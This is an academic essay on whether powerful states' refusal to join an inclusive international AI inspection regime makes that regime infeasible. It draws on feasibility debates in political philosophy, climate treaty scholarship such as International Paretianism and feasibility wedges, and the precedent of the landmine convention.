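Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that some member starts a secret project, and that inspectors would find 30 per cent of such projects. The chance of an undetected project is then 14 per cent a year, and A would have a good reason to stay out. If better inspections found 90 per cent of secret projects, the chance would fall to 2 per cent, and A would have a much weaker reason to stay out.

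In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) distinguishes justified from unjustified refusals to join agreements on aims that states are morally required to pursue together, such as peace and the avoidance of environmental disaster. States often disagree reasonably about how to achieve these aims. A state may therefore refuse an agreement in good faith if it thinks the agreement would not work, but it must propose a feasible alternative. It may not refuse because it wants to benefit from other states' efforts without contributing, or because it relies on beliefs that nearly all informed scientists reject. It also may not insist on its own scheme if splitting the world between two schemes would defeat the purpose of both. Other states may pressure a state that refuses for such reasons, and perhaps even coerce it, if this is proportionate and prudent.

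A could do quite well by this standard, since it sincerely fears cheating and has proposed the exclusive regime as an alternative. But Christiano's rule protects A from having to join an agreement it reasonably rejects. It does not require C to accept A's alternative, which C can also refuse in good faith. If A is only trying to keep its lead, the rule may not protect it.

A justified refusal usually depends on circumstances that can change. Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, thinks a poor country may reasonably insist on burning coal to develop if it has no renewable energy, but not if other countries will help it build some. State A could likewise say that it will join once inspectors can find nine out of ten secret projects. If it would refuse however many they could find, fear of cheating is not its real reason.

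If A's fear is justified, A can argue that the inclusive regime would be dangerous, or at least not significantly safer than the exclusive one, and so fails the comparative-benefit test on its merits. A doesn't need to claim that the regime is infeasible. C can then examine A's evidence. C might point out that B could cheat in the exclusive regime too, and A might reply that inspecting two states is easier than inspecting fifty. The debate is then about A's reasons for refusing rather than the refusal itself.

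### Looking after one's own

A might admit that it wants to keep its lead and argue that this is reasonable because any government in its place would do the same. Cohen considers a similar reply from the rich, who tell the poor that they would behave the same way if they were rich. He answers that a slave need not be impressed when his master makes the same argument. The claim may be true, but it does not justify what people in that position usually do.

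Cohen allows people to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, even when this leaves the badly off worse off than they need be. He also accepts that people may demand higher pay if their work would otherwise make them worse off than others. A could appeal to the second exception if joining would burden it far more than it burdened other states. The obvious remedy would then be to compensate A.

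In *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, Estlund (1998) argues that these allowances are too narrow. He imagines Paul, who happily runs a restaurant for $30,000 a year but dreams of becoming a doctor in a poor area. His wife, Pauline, wants to leave accountancy to design children's clothes. Paul will become a doctor only for $100,000 a year, because a lower salary would not let Pauline pursue her project too. His demand leads to inequality, but it comes from love and fairness within the family, not greed. Estlund thinks anyone who permits some self-interest must also permit motives like these.

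Governments have a similar defence. A's ministers may be refusing for the sake of citizens they have promised to protect, rather than for themselves. This makes their motive more respectable, but in the invented case it gives them little reason to refuse, because the inclusive regime would be significantly safer and A's citizens would presumably share in this safety. They would lose their country's advantage over others. Paul can ask for more money so that his wife can have a fulfilling career, but he could hardly demand that the poor accept a greater risk of death so that his family could stay richer than everyone else.

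### Legislatures and voters

A's president may want to join but be unable to get the treaty through the legislature. Under Cohen's test, a talented person who would work just as hard after a tax rise can truthfully say that other talented people would not, and does not have to justify the others' attitude. The president can likewise report that the legislators will vote no, but to do so honestly, the president would have to submit the treaty and argue for it. A president who campaigns against inspections and then regrets that the legislature won't accept them is more like the academics who say "academics will go abroad".

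Even a sincere president is only one part of A. If C asks why A refuses and the president answers that the legislature refuses, C still has to ask the legislature why. The legislators may blame the voters, and the voters may have a good reason or a bad one. Each official's excuse could be sound, but A as a whole still has to justify its refusal if it uses that refusal to argue for ruling over C.

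Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, describes an influential argument that climate regimes are infeasible if they make the current citizens of powerful countries worse off. Christiano agrees that rich democracies have often failed foreigners because they favour their own citizens, but he doubts that their voters must always put themselves first. Concern for foreigners partly motivated the protests against the Vietnam War, and some countries give well over the recommended 0.7 per cent of GDP in development aid.

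Buchanan and Keohane think a standard of legitimacy should help correct this bias. They want global institutions to take account of people whom democratic governments tend to ignore. If A could rule out every alternative that its voters disliked, the comparative-benefit test would reproduce the bias.

### A state is not one person

Unlike the kidnapper, who has one mind and can release the child whenever he likes, a state has millions of citizens and a changing government. The political theorist Charles Beitz, whom Stilz discusses, observed that states lack the unified consciousness and rational will that make someone a person. State A could say that C therefore has nobody to ask to justify A's refusal.

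Stilz agrees that states are not moral persons but thinks they can have rights because these protect their members' interests. A university, for example, can own its buildings even though no group of professors or students owns them. On this view, A's right to make its own decisions comes from its citizens' interest in governing themselves, and the equal interests of people elsewhere limit it. If A is enough of an agent to have the right to refuse treaties and to rule over C, it is also enough of an agent to give reasons. Stilz quotes President George H. W. Bush's 1992 remark that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation" and criticizes it as a refusal to justify American emissions. We can understand that criticism without a theory of group minds.

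Cohen's test does not depend on finding an individual at fault, because he is more interested in whether an argument works than in whom to blame. Each rich person makes only a tiny difference to the economy, and many have never thought about it, but the incentives argument still fails if the rich cannot justify the behaviour it relies on. A's argument can fail in the same way even if no individual citizen has done anything wrong.

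### Standards for the world as it is

The reply that most troubles critics of A is that people need standards of legitimacy to decide which institutions to support now. If an institution could lose its legitimacy because of a rival that will never exist, states might stop supporting the only protection they have.

This is a good reason for C not to wreck the exclusive regime while waiting for a better one. But A needs guidance too. If we treat A's refusal as fixed, the standard can guide C's response but cannot require A to stop refusing. A is also the one claiming a right to rule, so it would be odd to exempt its conduct from the standard.

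Appealing to practicality also does not settle which facts to take as given. Spiekermann argues in *Political Feasibility is Political* that "ought implies can" applies to a particular person at a particular time, so it does not suit political theory, which usually deals with groups and institutions over long periods. Theorists still need feasibility constraints, but choosing them is a political decision that they have to justify. C has a reason to treat A's refusal as fixed, because C cannot change it, but this does not give A a reason to do the same.

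Stilz would reject the exclusive regime even if it worked well. She argues that a few great powers cannot gain legitimate authority over other peoples just by solving a global problem, because those peoples are entitled to a say in the rules. This standard is more demanding than Buchanan and Keohane's. Defenders of the exclusive regime could object that a say in the rules would matter little after a catastrophe. Stilz is discussing institutions of the more distant future, however, and leaves open whether states should pursue them now.

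### What justice requires and what a state ought to do

A defender of the exclusive regime might concede that justice requires an inclusive regime but argue that, because one is infeasible, states have no obligation to create it all things considered, that is, once they have weighed every relevant reason. Southwood's *Feasibility as a constraint on 'ought all-things-considered'* examines the general view behind this argument, that infeasibility limits what states ought to do all things considered but not what justice requires of them.

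Cohen seems to hold this view. In a later book that Southwood quotes, he wrote that a just distribution may be impossible "since powerful people will block it". This is compatible with what he said about the kidnapper. Other people may have to settle for less than justice because the powerful block it, but the powerful cannot justify blocking it by saying that justice is impossible.

Southwood thinks the compromise fails. Suppose that justice requires Australia to abolish all social hierarchies, but that doing so would destroy the Great Barrier Reef, which is reason enough not to. Suppose too that abolishing them is infeasible for a separate reason: Australia's political institutions are not capable of it. Circumstances then change so that the reef would survive. If a state ought to do what justice requires unless something outweighs it, Australia now ought to abolish the hierarchies, all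 things considered. On the compromise view, this implies that abolishing them has become feasible. That would be bizarre, because the change affected the reef and left Australia's institutions no more capable than before.

Defenders of the compromise could say that a requirement of justice determines what someone ought to do, all things considered, only if nothing outweighs it and the act is feasible. Southwood objects that this doesn't explain why feasibility should matter in this way when, say, the day of the week does not. The compromise may survive this objection, because his own view that infeasible options are not worth deliberating about suggests an explanation. If the all-things-considered "ought" is meant to answer what to do, it makes sense to apply it only to options that someone could choose.

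The compromise could excuse A from creating the whole regime by itself, but not from joining it, because joining is feasible for A unless A's refusal is robust and we accept the dispositional account.

C's position is different, and Southwood draws a distinction that helps to describe it. "Justice requires" can mean that something is necessary for justice, as exercise may be necessary for happiness, or that justice demands it of someone, as the law demands that drivers wear seat belts. An inclusive regime may be necessary for just AI governance even though C cannot create one and violates no demand by failing to. If justice also demands that A join, A can meet that demand by signing the treaty and keeping to it.

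## How climate treaty debates treated unwilling states

Climate negotiators have spent decades trying to win over states that do not want to cut their emissions. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have therefore argued at length about whether a state's unwillingness limits which institutions are feasible. Some concluded that the victims of climate change may have to pay the large emitters to cooperate.

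### No state worse off

In *International Paretianism* (2013), the law professors Posner and Weisbach argued that a climate treaty is feasible only if it leaves no member worse off than it would be without a treaty. Each state judges this by its own view of its interests. In an earlier book, which Bernstein quotes, they wrote that "all states must believe themselves better off by their lights". They named this condition International Paretianism after the economic term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

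Posner and Weisbach offer their Pareto condition only as a test of feasibility, to stop people from recommending treaties that states will reject. Although economists usually regard a Pareto improvement as a good thing, Posner and Weisbach do not claim that meeting the condition makes a treaty good. A government that cares about only a few of its citizens may sign a treaty that is terrible for the rest.

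Some participants in the climate treaty debates argued from history that states generally join treaties that benefit them. Most treaties deal with routine matters such as extradition and embassies, and each party gains from them. Major international institutions generally let states veto decisions, opt out or avoid enforcement. Even the Montreal Protocol, which cut the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits this pattern, because the United States pushed for it after concluding that the benefits to Americans would exceed the costs.

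Posner and Weisbach also think their opponents are inconsistent. Some propose giving everyone in the world an equal right to emit, but they do not propose dividing every country's natural resources equally, presumably because they know states would refuse. Posner and Weisbach think states are just as likely to refuse equal emission rights.

Hunter (2021), in *Climate justice and feasibility*, replies that International Paretianism is only a soft constraint, because states could act for reasons other than their citizens' common interest. Posner and Weisbach could accept this, since they present the condition as a generalisation from experience and allow that people's moral views might change. But if Hunter is right, a fair treaty that fails the condition is unlikely but still possible, and people can still compare it with the alternatives.

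### Why the vulnerable end up paying

A hypothetical example shows how the condition leads to payments from victims to emitters. Suppose a treaty would cost a large emitter 5 units and spare it 2 units of climate damage. It would cost a low-lying island state 1 unit and spare it 10.

| | Net gain without a payment | If the island pays 3 | If the island pays 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large emitter | −3 | 0 | 6 |
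| Island state | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The two states together gain 6 units, but the emitter will not join unless someone pays it at least 3, and only the island has gains to pay with. In Budolfson's real-world version, countries such as Tuvalu would make large payments to countries such as the United States, an arrangement he calls massively unjust.

Any payment from 3 to 9 units satisfies International Paretianism. Posner and Weisbach say that their condition does not settle how to divide the gains, so ethics may have a role. But they recognise that self-interested states would each try to get as much as possible, so bargaining power would decide the division. They admit that they do not know whether this objection is correct. They suggest that voters might punish a leader for making them worse off but not for accepting a smaller gain, which would give well-meaning leaders some freedom. The Stanford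 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* points out that, as Posner and Weisbach acknowledge, some powerful states may demand so much compensation that others have to bear more than their fair share.

Posner and Weisbach apply the same reasoning to poor countries that demand justice. If India's voters would reject any treaty that did not give India a large share of the gains, the other states would have to give India that share. But if India demanded more than the treaty's total gains, there would be no treaty. Posner and Weisbach therefore worry that moral arguments could prevent an agreement, because there may be no limit to the compensation people think they deserve. On this approach, a demand for justice limits what is feasible as much as an equally firm demand to keep an unfair advantage.

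### Efficiency without sacrifice

Broome's *Do not ask for morality* starts from the view that emitting greenhouse gas is wrong. He does not think states are wholly selfish, since many of them promised cuts at the 2015 Paris climate meeting even though the cuts were not in their direct interest. But the promises were too small, and after twenty-five years of negotiations he doubts that governments will ask their citizens for large enough sacrifices. He therefore recommends what he calls efficiency without sacrifice, a policy that reduces emissions without making anyone worse off.

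He explains it with two islands. The wind carries smog from Windward Island's factories to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders could pay the Windward Islanders to pollute less, and both could benefit. People not yet born cannot pay anyone, so he supposes that the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back, and that the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind. The Windward Islanders can then reduce the smog and compensate themselves by keeping some of the gifts.

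The present generation can build wind farms instead of some of the roads and factories it would have left to its descendants. It consumes as much as before, and its descendants inherit fewer roads and factories but a better climate. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) proposes an international bank that would help finance this switch with long-term bonds.

Broome admits that this policy perpetuates an injustice. If a man keeps his neighbour awake every night and then accepts money to be quiet, both are better off, but the neighbour had to pay him to stop wronging her. He thinks the injustice of climate change is mainly between people alive now, since future people will probably be richer and will inherit a great deal. Broome would reduce this injustice by giving most of the gains to those who have suffered most.

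Broome and Foley deny that the present generation has any right to compensation. They recommend compensation only because negotiators have shown they will not accept a sacrifice. Their position is like that of a friend who advises the parents to pay the kidnapper in Cohen's example. A large emitter, like the kidnapper, could not use the argument to justify its own refusal.

### Can payments leave everyone better off?

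Budolfson doubts that payments between countries could do what Posner and Weisbach need them to. He cites RICE, an economic model by William Nordhaus that divides the world into regions. Until nearly 2100, the optimal uniform carbon tax in this model leaves every region with lower output than it would have without a climate policy. Poor regions would therefore lose output even before paying rich ones anything.

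If the tax reduces the output of three regions from 100, 50 and 10 units to 98, 49 and 9, the total falls from 160 to 156. Whatever transfers the regions make within the present generation, at least one will have less than before.

Payments from poor countries such as Tuvalu are too small to compensate rich countries for cutting emissions, though they might be enough if funded by transfers from the future, as Broome proposes. But if such transfers are possible, a rich country can compensate its present citizens at the expense of its own richer descendants, and it does not need money from poor countries. Budolfson allows that a few countries, perhaps Russia and Canada, might not lose enough from climate change for this to work.

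Posner and Weisbach could reply that they are concerned with what states believe to be in their interest, not with output. A state that cares about its citizens' grandchildren may think a treaty worth joining even if it reduces output for decades. This reply is fair, but such a state also needs less compensation, which weakens the case for making Tuvalu pay.

Lawlor argues that Broome's version is also flawed and could harm both present and future generations. Budolfson worries that the only politically possible transfers from the future might be bad ones, such as cuts to schools that future poor people will need. But he thinks a well-designed version could be fairer than Broome supposes. A carbon tax hurts poor people alive today as well as rich ones, and it may be better for much richer people in the future to bear the cost.

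### What Caney expects of voters

The philosopher Simon Caney accepts that a climate treaty must be one that countries will enter. But according to Posner's *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, Caney rejects the claim that the treaty must therefore leave every state better off by its own judgment. If a government refuses a fair treaty because voters would punish it for complying, Caney says, the voters have a duty not to punish it. Posner replies that voters do not recognise this duty, so "we are back where we started". He thinks Caney has weakened the feasibility constraint to almost nothing, and he cites the European Union's retreat on climate rules as evidence that feasibility has to come first.

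Posner predicts what voters will do and Caney says what they ought to do, so both could be right. A diplomat drafting a treaty this year should probably plan around the voters' reluctance, but that does not release the voters from their duty.

Caney does not rely only on people's sense of duty, either. *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney 2016) lists six responses to states and people who do not do their part. Others could settle for a less ambitious target, make extra cuts themselves, or accept policies that harm third parties. They could compromise on other values, for example by flooding a beautiful valley for hydroelectric power. They could let the victims of climate change impose burdens on those who will not comply, or change the incentives that lead to noncompliance.

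The best response depends on who is acting. It would be unreasonable to ask a Bangladeshi villager, but not a wealthy American, to make up for other people's emissions. The options also change over time. When an old power station is about to close, for instance, campaigners have a chance they lacked ten years earlier to replace it with a cleaner one. Posner's reply does not count against changing the incentives of those who refuse or imposing burdens on them, because neither requires them to recognise a duty.

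### Why the argument for paying is invalid

Budolfson sets out the argument for compensating large emitters roughly as follows:

1. States act only in the interests of their current citizens, so a treaty that requires a state to act against those interests is infeasible.
2. The best climate policy would leave the current citizens of many rich states worse off than they would be with no policy, unless someone compensated them.
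3. So the best feasible policy compensates them.

He thinks the conclusion does not follow, even if states are entirely selfish. A state's interest depends on what other states do, and they can penalise it for staying out. Suppose joining would leave a state 40 units worse off than if no treaty existed. If other states have already made the treaty, and their tariffs will cost the state 50 units if it stays out, joining is in its interest, so it will join even though the treaty has made it worse off.

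The argument confuses two comparisons. A selfish state deciding whether to join compares joining with staying out. The second premise compares joining with a world with no treaty, which a single state may be unable to bring back.

Two of Posner and Weisbach's own examples support Budolfson. They illustrate their condition with tax policy, which must leave people at least as well off complying as cheating. Governments achieve this with audits and fines, and do not have to make every taxpayer better off than they would be without taxes. Posner and Weisbach also say that some authoritarian states joined human rights treaties in response to threats, and they count those treaties as meeting their condition. If joining under threat can meet the condition, a feasible climate treaty could use threats against large emitters instead of payments.

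### Feasibility wedges

The penalty for staying out of a treaty can grow as more states join. Suppose ten states make a climate treaty, and each one's tariffs cost any outsider 5 units a year. Three other states would lose 40, 53 and 58 units a year by joining.

| Members so far | Yearly cost of staying out | Next state to join | Yearly cost of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | First | 40 |
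| 11 | 55 | Second | 53 |
| 12 | 60 | Third | 58 |

The third state would have stayed out of a treaty with ten members, but it joins once there are twelve. None of the three then has a reason to leave, because the other twelve members' tariffs would cost it 60 units. The treaty needs enough founders to grow this way. With only seven, staying out would have cost 35 units and no other state would have joined.

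This assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but powerful ones probably would. If everyone expects retaliation, the original threat of tariffs is not credible. Budolfson thinks this is arguably the flaw in simple proposals for trade sanctions, including those of Nordhaus and Joseph Stiglitz.

He responds by adding what he calls feasibility wedges, which are features of a treaty, or of the strategy for introducing it, that each raise its chance of success but would not be enough alone. The treaty could begin with an emissions limit generous enough that nobody has to make costly cuts, then tighten it every year. States would then have little reason to delay joining, and early members could later sell emission permits to latecomers. An American president who supported the treaty could sign it early in their term and use the remaining years to defend its legality. A central administrator could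 hold the tariff revenue and withhold it from members that broke the rules. States could also adopt cheap measures that already benefit them, so the treaty would need to demand less and hostile states would have less reason to fight it.

Budolfson expects the process to take several decades and does not claim it is certain to work. He adds that the best way forward often looks infeasible beforehand, as it did at the height of US-Soviet tensions.

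There is some precedent for using trade in this way. The economist Scott Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that diplomats could use a trade barrier as a penalty in the Montreal Protocol. He thought diplomats would have needed a similar penalty for India if it refused an offer to help it replace coal. The Montreal Protocol, which Posner and Weisbach cite as an example of self-interest, therefore also relied on penalties. But the United States supported that treaty, so it is weaker evidence that penalties can move a leading power that objects.

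### Feasibility as fit with the powerful

Kingston (2021), in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*, defines political feasibility as the degree to which a proposal is consistent with the beliefs of "numerous and powerful constituencies". Politicians who call a proposal infeasible often mean it in this simpler sense. Kingston distinguishes political feasibility from theoretical feasibility, which concerns how societies could be organised at all.

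The definition suits Kingston's purpose of helping officials who favour climate action but answer to sceptical voters. These officials need arguments that their voters might accept. Kingston sees a place for philosophers who defend unpopular ideals, but warns that they may divide useful coalitions or seem irrelevant.

The definition also gives the powerful a great deal of influence over what counts as feasible. If A's generals decided that foreign inspectors were intolerable, the inclusive AI regime would become less politically feasible, even though A would be just as able to admit the inspectors as before. The same decision by the people of a small, poor state would make almost no difference. This is acceptable when C's diplomats are choosing which arguments to use on A, but in the comparative-benefit test it would give A and B a veto over alternatives.

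Kingston's own proposal is more helpful to outsiders. Kingston argues that richer states should bear more of the burden of climate action, but only for goals that states have already agreed to pursue together. Sceptical voters are more likely to accept this than a general duty to prevent disasters. C could similarly ask A to bear the cost of any AI safety goals that A has already accepted. However, A could limit what it owed by accepting very few goals.

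### What carries over to AI

International Paretianism may not count against the inclusive AI regime. The condition compares a treaty with no treaty, and the inclusive regime is much safer than no agreement, so A may well prefer it. A may be refusing only because it likes the exclusive regime even better. In that case, A is bargaining for a larger share of the gains, as the large emitter did when it asked for 9 units instead of 3. The inclusive regime fails the condition only if A would rather face the dangers of no agreement than give up its lead.

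The exclusive regime has to meet the condition too, and C may think it would be better off with no agreement than under a regime that excludes it. A and B could threaten C until joining was in its interest. But defending the regime's feasibility this way relies on Budolfson's point that states can change one another's interests, so A and B cannot then treat their own interests as fixed.

A also has a more direct interest in safety than a large emitter has in cutting emissions. Broome notes that most of the harm from a country's emissions falls on people elsewhere, many of them not yet born. An AI catastrophe could kill A's present citizens, so A should need less compensation for helping to prevent one. Other states can pay for inspections, but compensation may be harder to arrange if A and B each want a lead over the other, since no payment can give both of them that.

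Making the penalties large enough is a bigger difficulty. If A values its lead at 500 units a year and each outsider's tariffs cost it 5, more than 100 states would have to impose tariffs before A had a reason to join. Outsiders would have more influence if they controlled something that A could not easily replace, such as a component of the machines that make advanced chips. A single supplier might then put more pressure on A than a hundred states could with tariffs. But A could retaliate by cutting off AI services to C's hospitals and businesses, and the more they depended on those services, the less credible C's threat would be.

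Budolfson's treaty can also begin without the largest emitters, because every tonne of carbon that its members do not emit helps a little. An AI treaty without A and B would leave the two most advanced programmes untouched. Because carbon builds up in the atmosphere gradually, a climate treaty can start with generous limits and tighten them over decades. The same approach would be risky for an AI treaty. If it permitted almost everything for its first ten years, someone might build the system that its founders wanted to prevent.

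## How constraints change and how refusing states are bypassed

While A and B refuse an inclusive AI regime, C can try to change the conditions that lead them to refuse, or help other states build an institution that works without them. Both take time and money, and either could backfire. The comparative-benefit test accounts for these drawbacks by requiring an alternative to be both feasible and accessible without excessive transition costs.

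### Getting there and staying there

Lawford-Smith treats feasibility as having two parts. An outcome is accessible if some agent's actions could produce it, and stable if it would then last. (The comparative-benefit test uses "accessible" in a stricter sense that also concerns costs.) She admits that stability could instead count towards an outcome's desirability, since something that will soon collapse is rarely worth working for. But people who recommend an institution usually mean one that will last for some time. A temporary arrangement, such as a six-month pause while diplomats draft a treaty, can still be worth having if it leads to something better.

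Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that states will establish the inclusive regime, and a 5 per cent chance each year that it will collapse. The chance that they establish it and it lasts ten years is then only about 30 per cent. These figures can change, because institutions can affect their own stability. Lawford-Smith cites G. A. Cohen's suggestion that we should ask whether we can change institutions so that they can then change people. For example, officials who have worked beside foreign inspectors for five years may be less afraid of them than when they started.

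Stability also affects which transition costs are excessive. If moving to the inclusive regime would lose 30 units of value, and the regime would be 4 units a year better than the exclusive one, the gains would take seven and a half years to make up for the loss. The transition costs would be reasonable if the regime lasted for decades, but excessive if it collapsed after five years.

The original test did not specify how likely success has to be. Buchanan and Keohane came closer to an answer in a later paper about military intervention, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*. They considered an institution that repeatedly fails at one of its main tasks, obstructs others who would do it, and is unlikely to improve much. They argued that people may try to develop a better one if there is a "reasonable probability" that they can create and sustain it and an acceptably low risk that the attempt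 will do harm. This standard requires much more than a nonzero chance of success, but much less than a guarantee.

It also matters who causes the transition costs. Training inspectors costs money whatever anyone thinks of the regime. But if A threatens to cut off C's access to AI services unless C stops campaigning for the inclusive regime, A chooses to create that cost. C has to plan around the threat, but A cannot use it to show C that the inclusive regime is inaccessible, just as Cohen's kidnapper cannot justify the ransom by pointing out that he will keep the child unless he is paid.

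### Becoming able

Lawford-Smith's unregistered Australians could easily become able to vote. But sometimes agents could gain an ability but probably won't, and gaining it may depend on other people. For instance, someone who wants to form a group needs at least one other willing person. C may be unable to build a respected inspection agency by itself, but it might found one with two other excluded states, and they could then persuade a fourth to join.

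Other constraints weaken gradually. Lawford-Smith contrasts forcing reforms on people whose religion opposes them with improving science education so that fewer people hold the beliefs behind the opposition. The example is rather uncharitable to religious people, but it shows that the same obstacle can require very different methods depending on how long reformers are willing to wait.

Institutions sometimes develop even though no one could have deliberately created them. Southwood suggests that the only realistic hope for democracy in Equatorial Guinea may be that core democratic institutions evolve gradually and social norms then sustain them. If so, judging the feasibility of democracy there by whether any agent could establish it would be too pessimistic. An inclusive AI regime might similarly grow out of shared technical standards and routine contact between laboratories, even if no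 government could have negotiated it from scratch.

### Duties to make an outcome reachable

Pablo Gilabert, who developed the account of hard and soft constraints with Lawford-Smith, argues that people can have duties concerning an outcome that is currently out of reach. These include dynamic duties, which are duties to expand what they will be able to do. He used the idea to defend human rights to basic goods such as food and health care. A poor government that cannot provide health care for all its citizens this year may still have a duty to train nurses and build clinics so that it can do so later.

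This is compatible with the principle that "ought" implies "can", because the duty is to take a step the government can take now. It also fits Southwood's view that infeasible options are not worth deliberating about. C can deliberate about whether to make the inclusive regime easier to create, even though it should not deliberate about whether to create it this afternoon.

Dynamic duties could become absurdly demanding if every good outcome created one, so they have to depend on the value of the outcome, the cost of the step and how much the step would raise the outcome's chance. Suppose a research programme would raise the chance of an inclusive regime from 2 to 6 per cent, and the regime would be worth 100 units to C. The programme is worth up to 4 units, so C has a good reason to fund it if it costs 3, even though the regime will probably never exist, but should spend the money on something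 else if it costs 10.

Southwood and Goodin consider the objection that reformers will neglect the campaign for open borders because life is short and other good causes are more likely to succeed. They reply that this makes success improbable, not infeasible. They also think people have reasons to campaign that do not depend on winning, such as holding rulers to account for what they could be doing. If enough people campaign for these reasons, they may even succeed. But a small foreign ministry still has to consider the odds when deciding how many diplomats to assign to a campaign.

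Dynamic duties matter more for A than for C. If A's refusal is robust, then on the dispositional account joining is infeasible for A and it has no duty to join. But it may still have a duty to become a state that could join, and a duty not to make joining harder. For example, it should not sign twenty-year contracts promising its AI companies that foreign inspectors will not enter their buildings. Carey points out that when we blame people for failing to do something now infeasible for them, we usually assume they could have acted differently earlier. If A signs those contracts, the fact that they leave it no choice in ten years will not excuse it.

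A government could abuse the idea of a dynamic duty by claiming indefinitely that it is preparing to join. But the duty requires particular steps, so outsiders can check whether the government has taken them.

### The ship in the storm

Southwood and Goodin discuss a case called the Storm, from unpublished work by Matthew Lindauer and Southwood. A ship is too heavy to survive a storm, and the captain can lighten it only by having the passengers thrown overboard. Many people are inclined to say that it isn't feasible for the captain to save the ship. They seem to be counting only the morally permissible ways of saving it.

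On this reading, an outcome is infeasible if every route to it is wrong. Southwood and Goodin accept that people sometimes use the word this way, but they deny that the claim can then end a moral argument. The captain ought not to save the ship, because the only way to save it is monstrous. This is a moral judgement about the method, and calling the rescue infeasible reaches the same conclusion while hiding that judgement. Southwood reports evidence from his work with Lindauer that people are reluctant to call an option with serious costs feasible, but that this reluctance can disappear once someone states the costs. They may have been using "infeasible" to warn about the costs.

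Hardly anyone disputes the moral judgement in the Storm, but people would dispute it for AI regimes. Suppose C could bring about the inclusive regime only by blackmailing the president of B. The regime itself would violate nobody's basic rights, so it would pass the test's moral clause, which covers the institution but not the route to it. The transition costs would not be high either, because blackmail takes few resources. The test therefore has a gap, and the simplest repair is to count an alternative as accessible only if someone could reach it by permissible means. People would then have to argue openly about which means are permissible. Most would reject blackmail, but they might disagree about trade restrictions that made A's poorest citizens poorer.

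Whether an outcome can be reached by decent means also depends on who is acting. Imagine that a tug near the sinking ship could easily tow it to safety, but the tug's captain refuses. The ship's own captain could still save it only by killing the passengers, but it would be outrageous for the tug's captain to conclude that the ship cannot be saved by decent means. A and B are in the position of the tug's captain. Even if every method open to C were wrong, A and B could create the inclusive regime by agreeing to it, which would wrong nobody.

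A permissible route may just take longer. If A's constitution barred foreign inspectors, its ministers could not properly admit them tomorrow, but they could start the process of amending it.

### Getting round a veto in advance

Buchanan and Keohane proposed an institution designed to work even when some states refuse to cooperate. The UN Security Council can authorise military force only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. Buchanan and Keohane thought the Council was legitimate but had repeatedly failed to stop atrocities, most terribly in Rwanda. The UN secretary-general had asked the permanent members not to use their vetoes in such cases, but Buchanan and Keohane thought the members were highly unlikely to agree.

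Unlike A, they concluded from this prediction that others may build something better, not that states should accept the Council as the best available option. In their terms, an institution has exclusive legitimacy if it is legitimate and nobody else may act in its area without its permission. They argued that the Council lacks exclusive legitimacy over intervention because it fails to act and is unlikely to reform.

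This distinction is awkward for A and B because even if C accepts that their regime is legitimate, it may still be free to help develop a rival. But the condition about risk limits what C may do. Setting up a rival inspection agency would probably be safe enough, but secretly building frontier AI to gain influence might not be.

Buchanan and Keohane first considered letting a coalition of democracies authorise interventions when the Council did not. They rejected this mainly because of how other states would react. Russia and China would see the coalition as a threat to their vetoes, and one of the two authors had attended meetings in China where the participants called a similar plan entirely unacceptable. Hostile states might close their airspace, form new alliances, or stop cooperating on trade and climate change. Buchanan and Keohane judged that the likely benefits did not justify these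 risks, but they did not call the coalition infeasible. The great powers' opposition was therefore a drawback that a large enough benefit could have outweighed.

They preferred a "precommitment regime", in which a democratic government would sign a contract authorising other democracies to intervene if, for example, a violent coup removed it from power. Those democracies could then act without waiting for the Council. A legitimate government could cancel the contract at any time, but coup leaders could not. Only violence would trigger an intervention, because it is too hard to judge whether an elected government is gradually becoming authoritarian.

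The Council could still cancel a contract, but this would take nine votes, and the veto would not apply.

| | What the Council must do | What one permanent member can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Present system | Find nine votes, with no veto, to authorise force | Block the intervention |
| Precommitment regime | Find nine votes to cancel the contract | Cast one vote against the contract |

A permanent member could therefore no longer block an intervention alone, because it would need eight allies to block the contract. The Council could still stop dangerous contracts, such as one that helped a government repress its own people or threaten its neighbours. Buchanan and Keohane thought Russia and China would find this less threatening than a coalition of democracies. They also argued that existing law permits such contracts, though they admitted they were not specialists in international law.

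The scheme is probably easier to create than to sustain. When a coup happens, the guarantors may be unwilling to send soldiers. Buchanan and Keohane therefore recommended very clear criteria for intervention, so that a guarantor that broke its promise would damage its reputation. They accepted that this might not be enough. A vulnerable government that relied on the promise could end up worse off than if it had never signed.

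The scheme avoids the veto because the state that needs help can consent to intervention on its own territory. C and its allies could likewise authorise one another to shut down a dangerous AI system in a member's data centre if that member lost control of it. They would not need A's permission, but the agreement would give them no power over A's data centres.

### Banning landmines without the great powers

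In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, without the United States, Russia or China. Earlier negotiations had worked by consensus, so any government could hold them up, and in 1996 they produced restrictions on mines but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban. At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegates could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before parts of the ban took effect. When the other states refused, it did not sign. The convention came into force in 1999.

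More than 160 states have joined the landmine convention, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The nuclear ban treaty has achieved nothing like this, because none of its members has nuclear weapons to give up. Many of the landmine convention's members had mines, and a country that clears its fields protects its farmers even if China keeps its stockpile. The members could therefore do much of what the convention was for without help from the great powers.

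The convention may also have influenced states that never joined. In 2014 the United States announced that it would stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But because it had never accepted a legal obligation, later governments could change the policy, and in 2024 it agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. Russia, which is not bound by the convention either, has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since invading in 2022.

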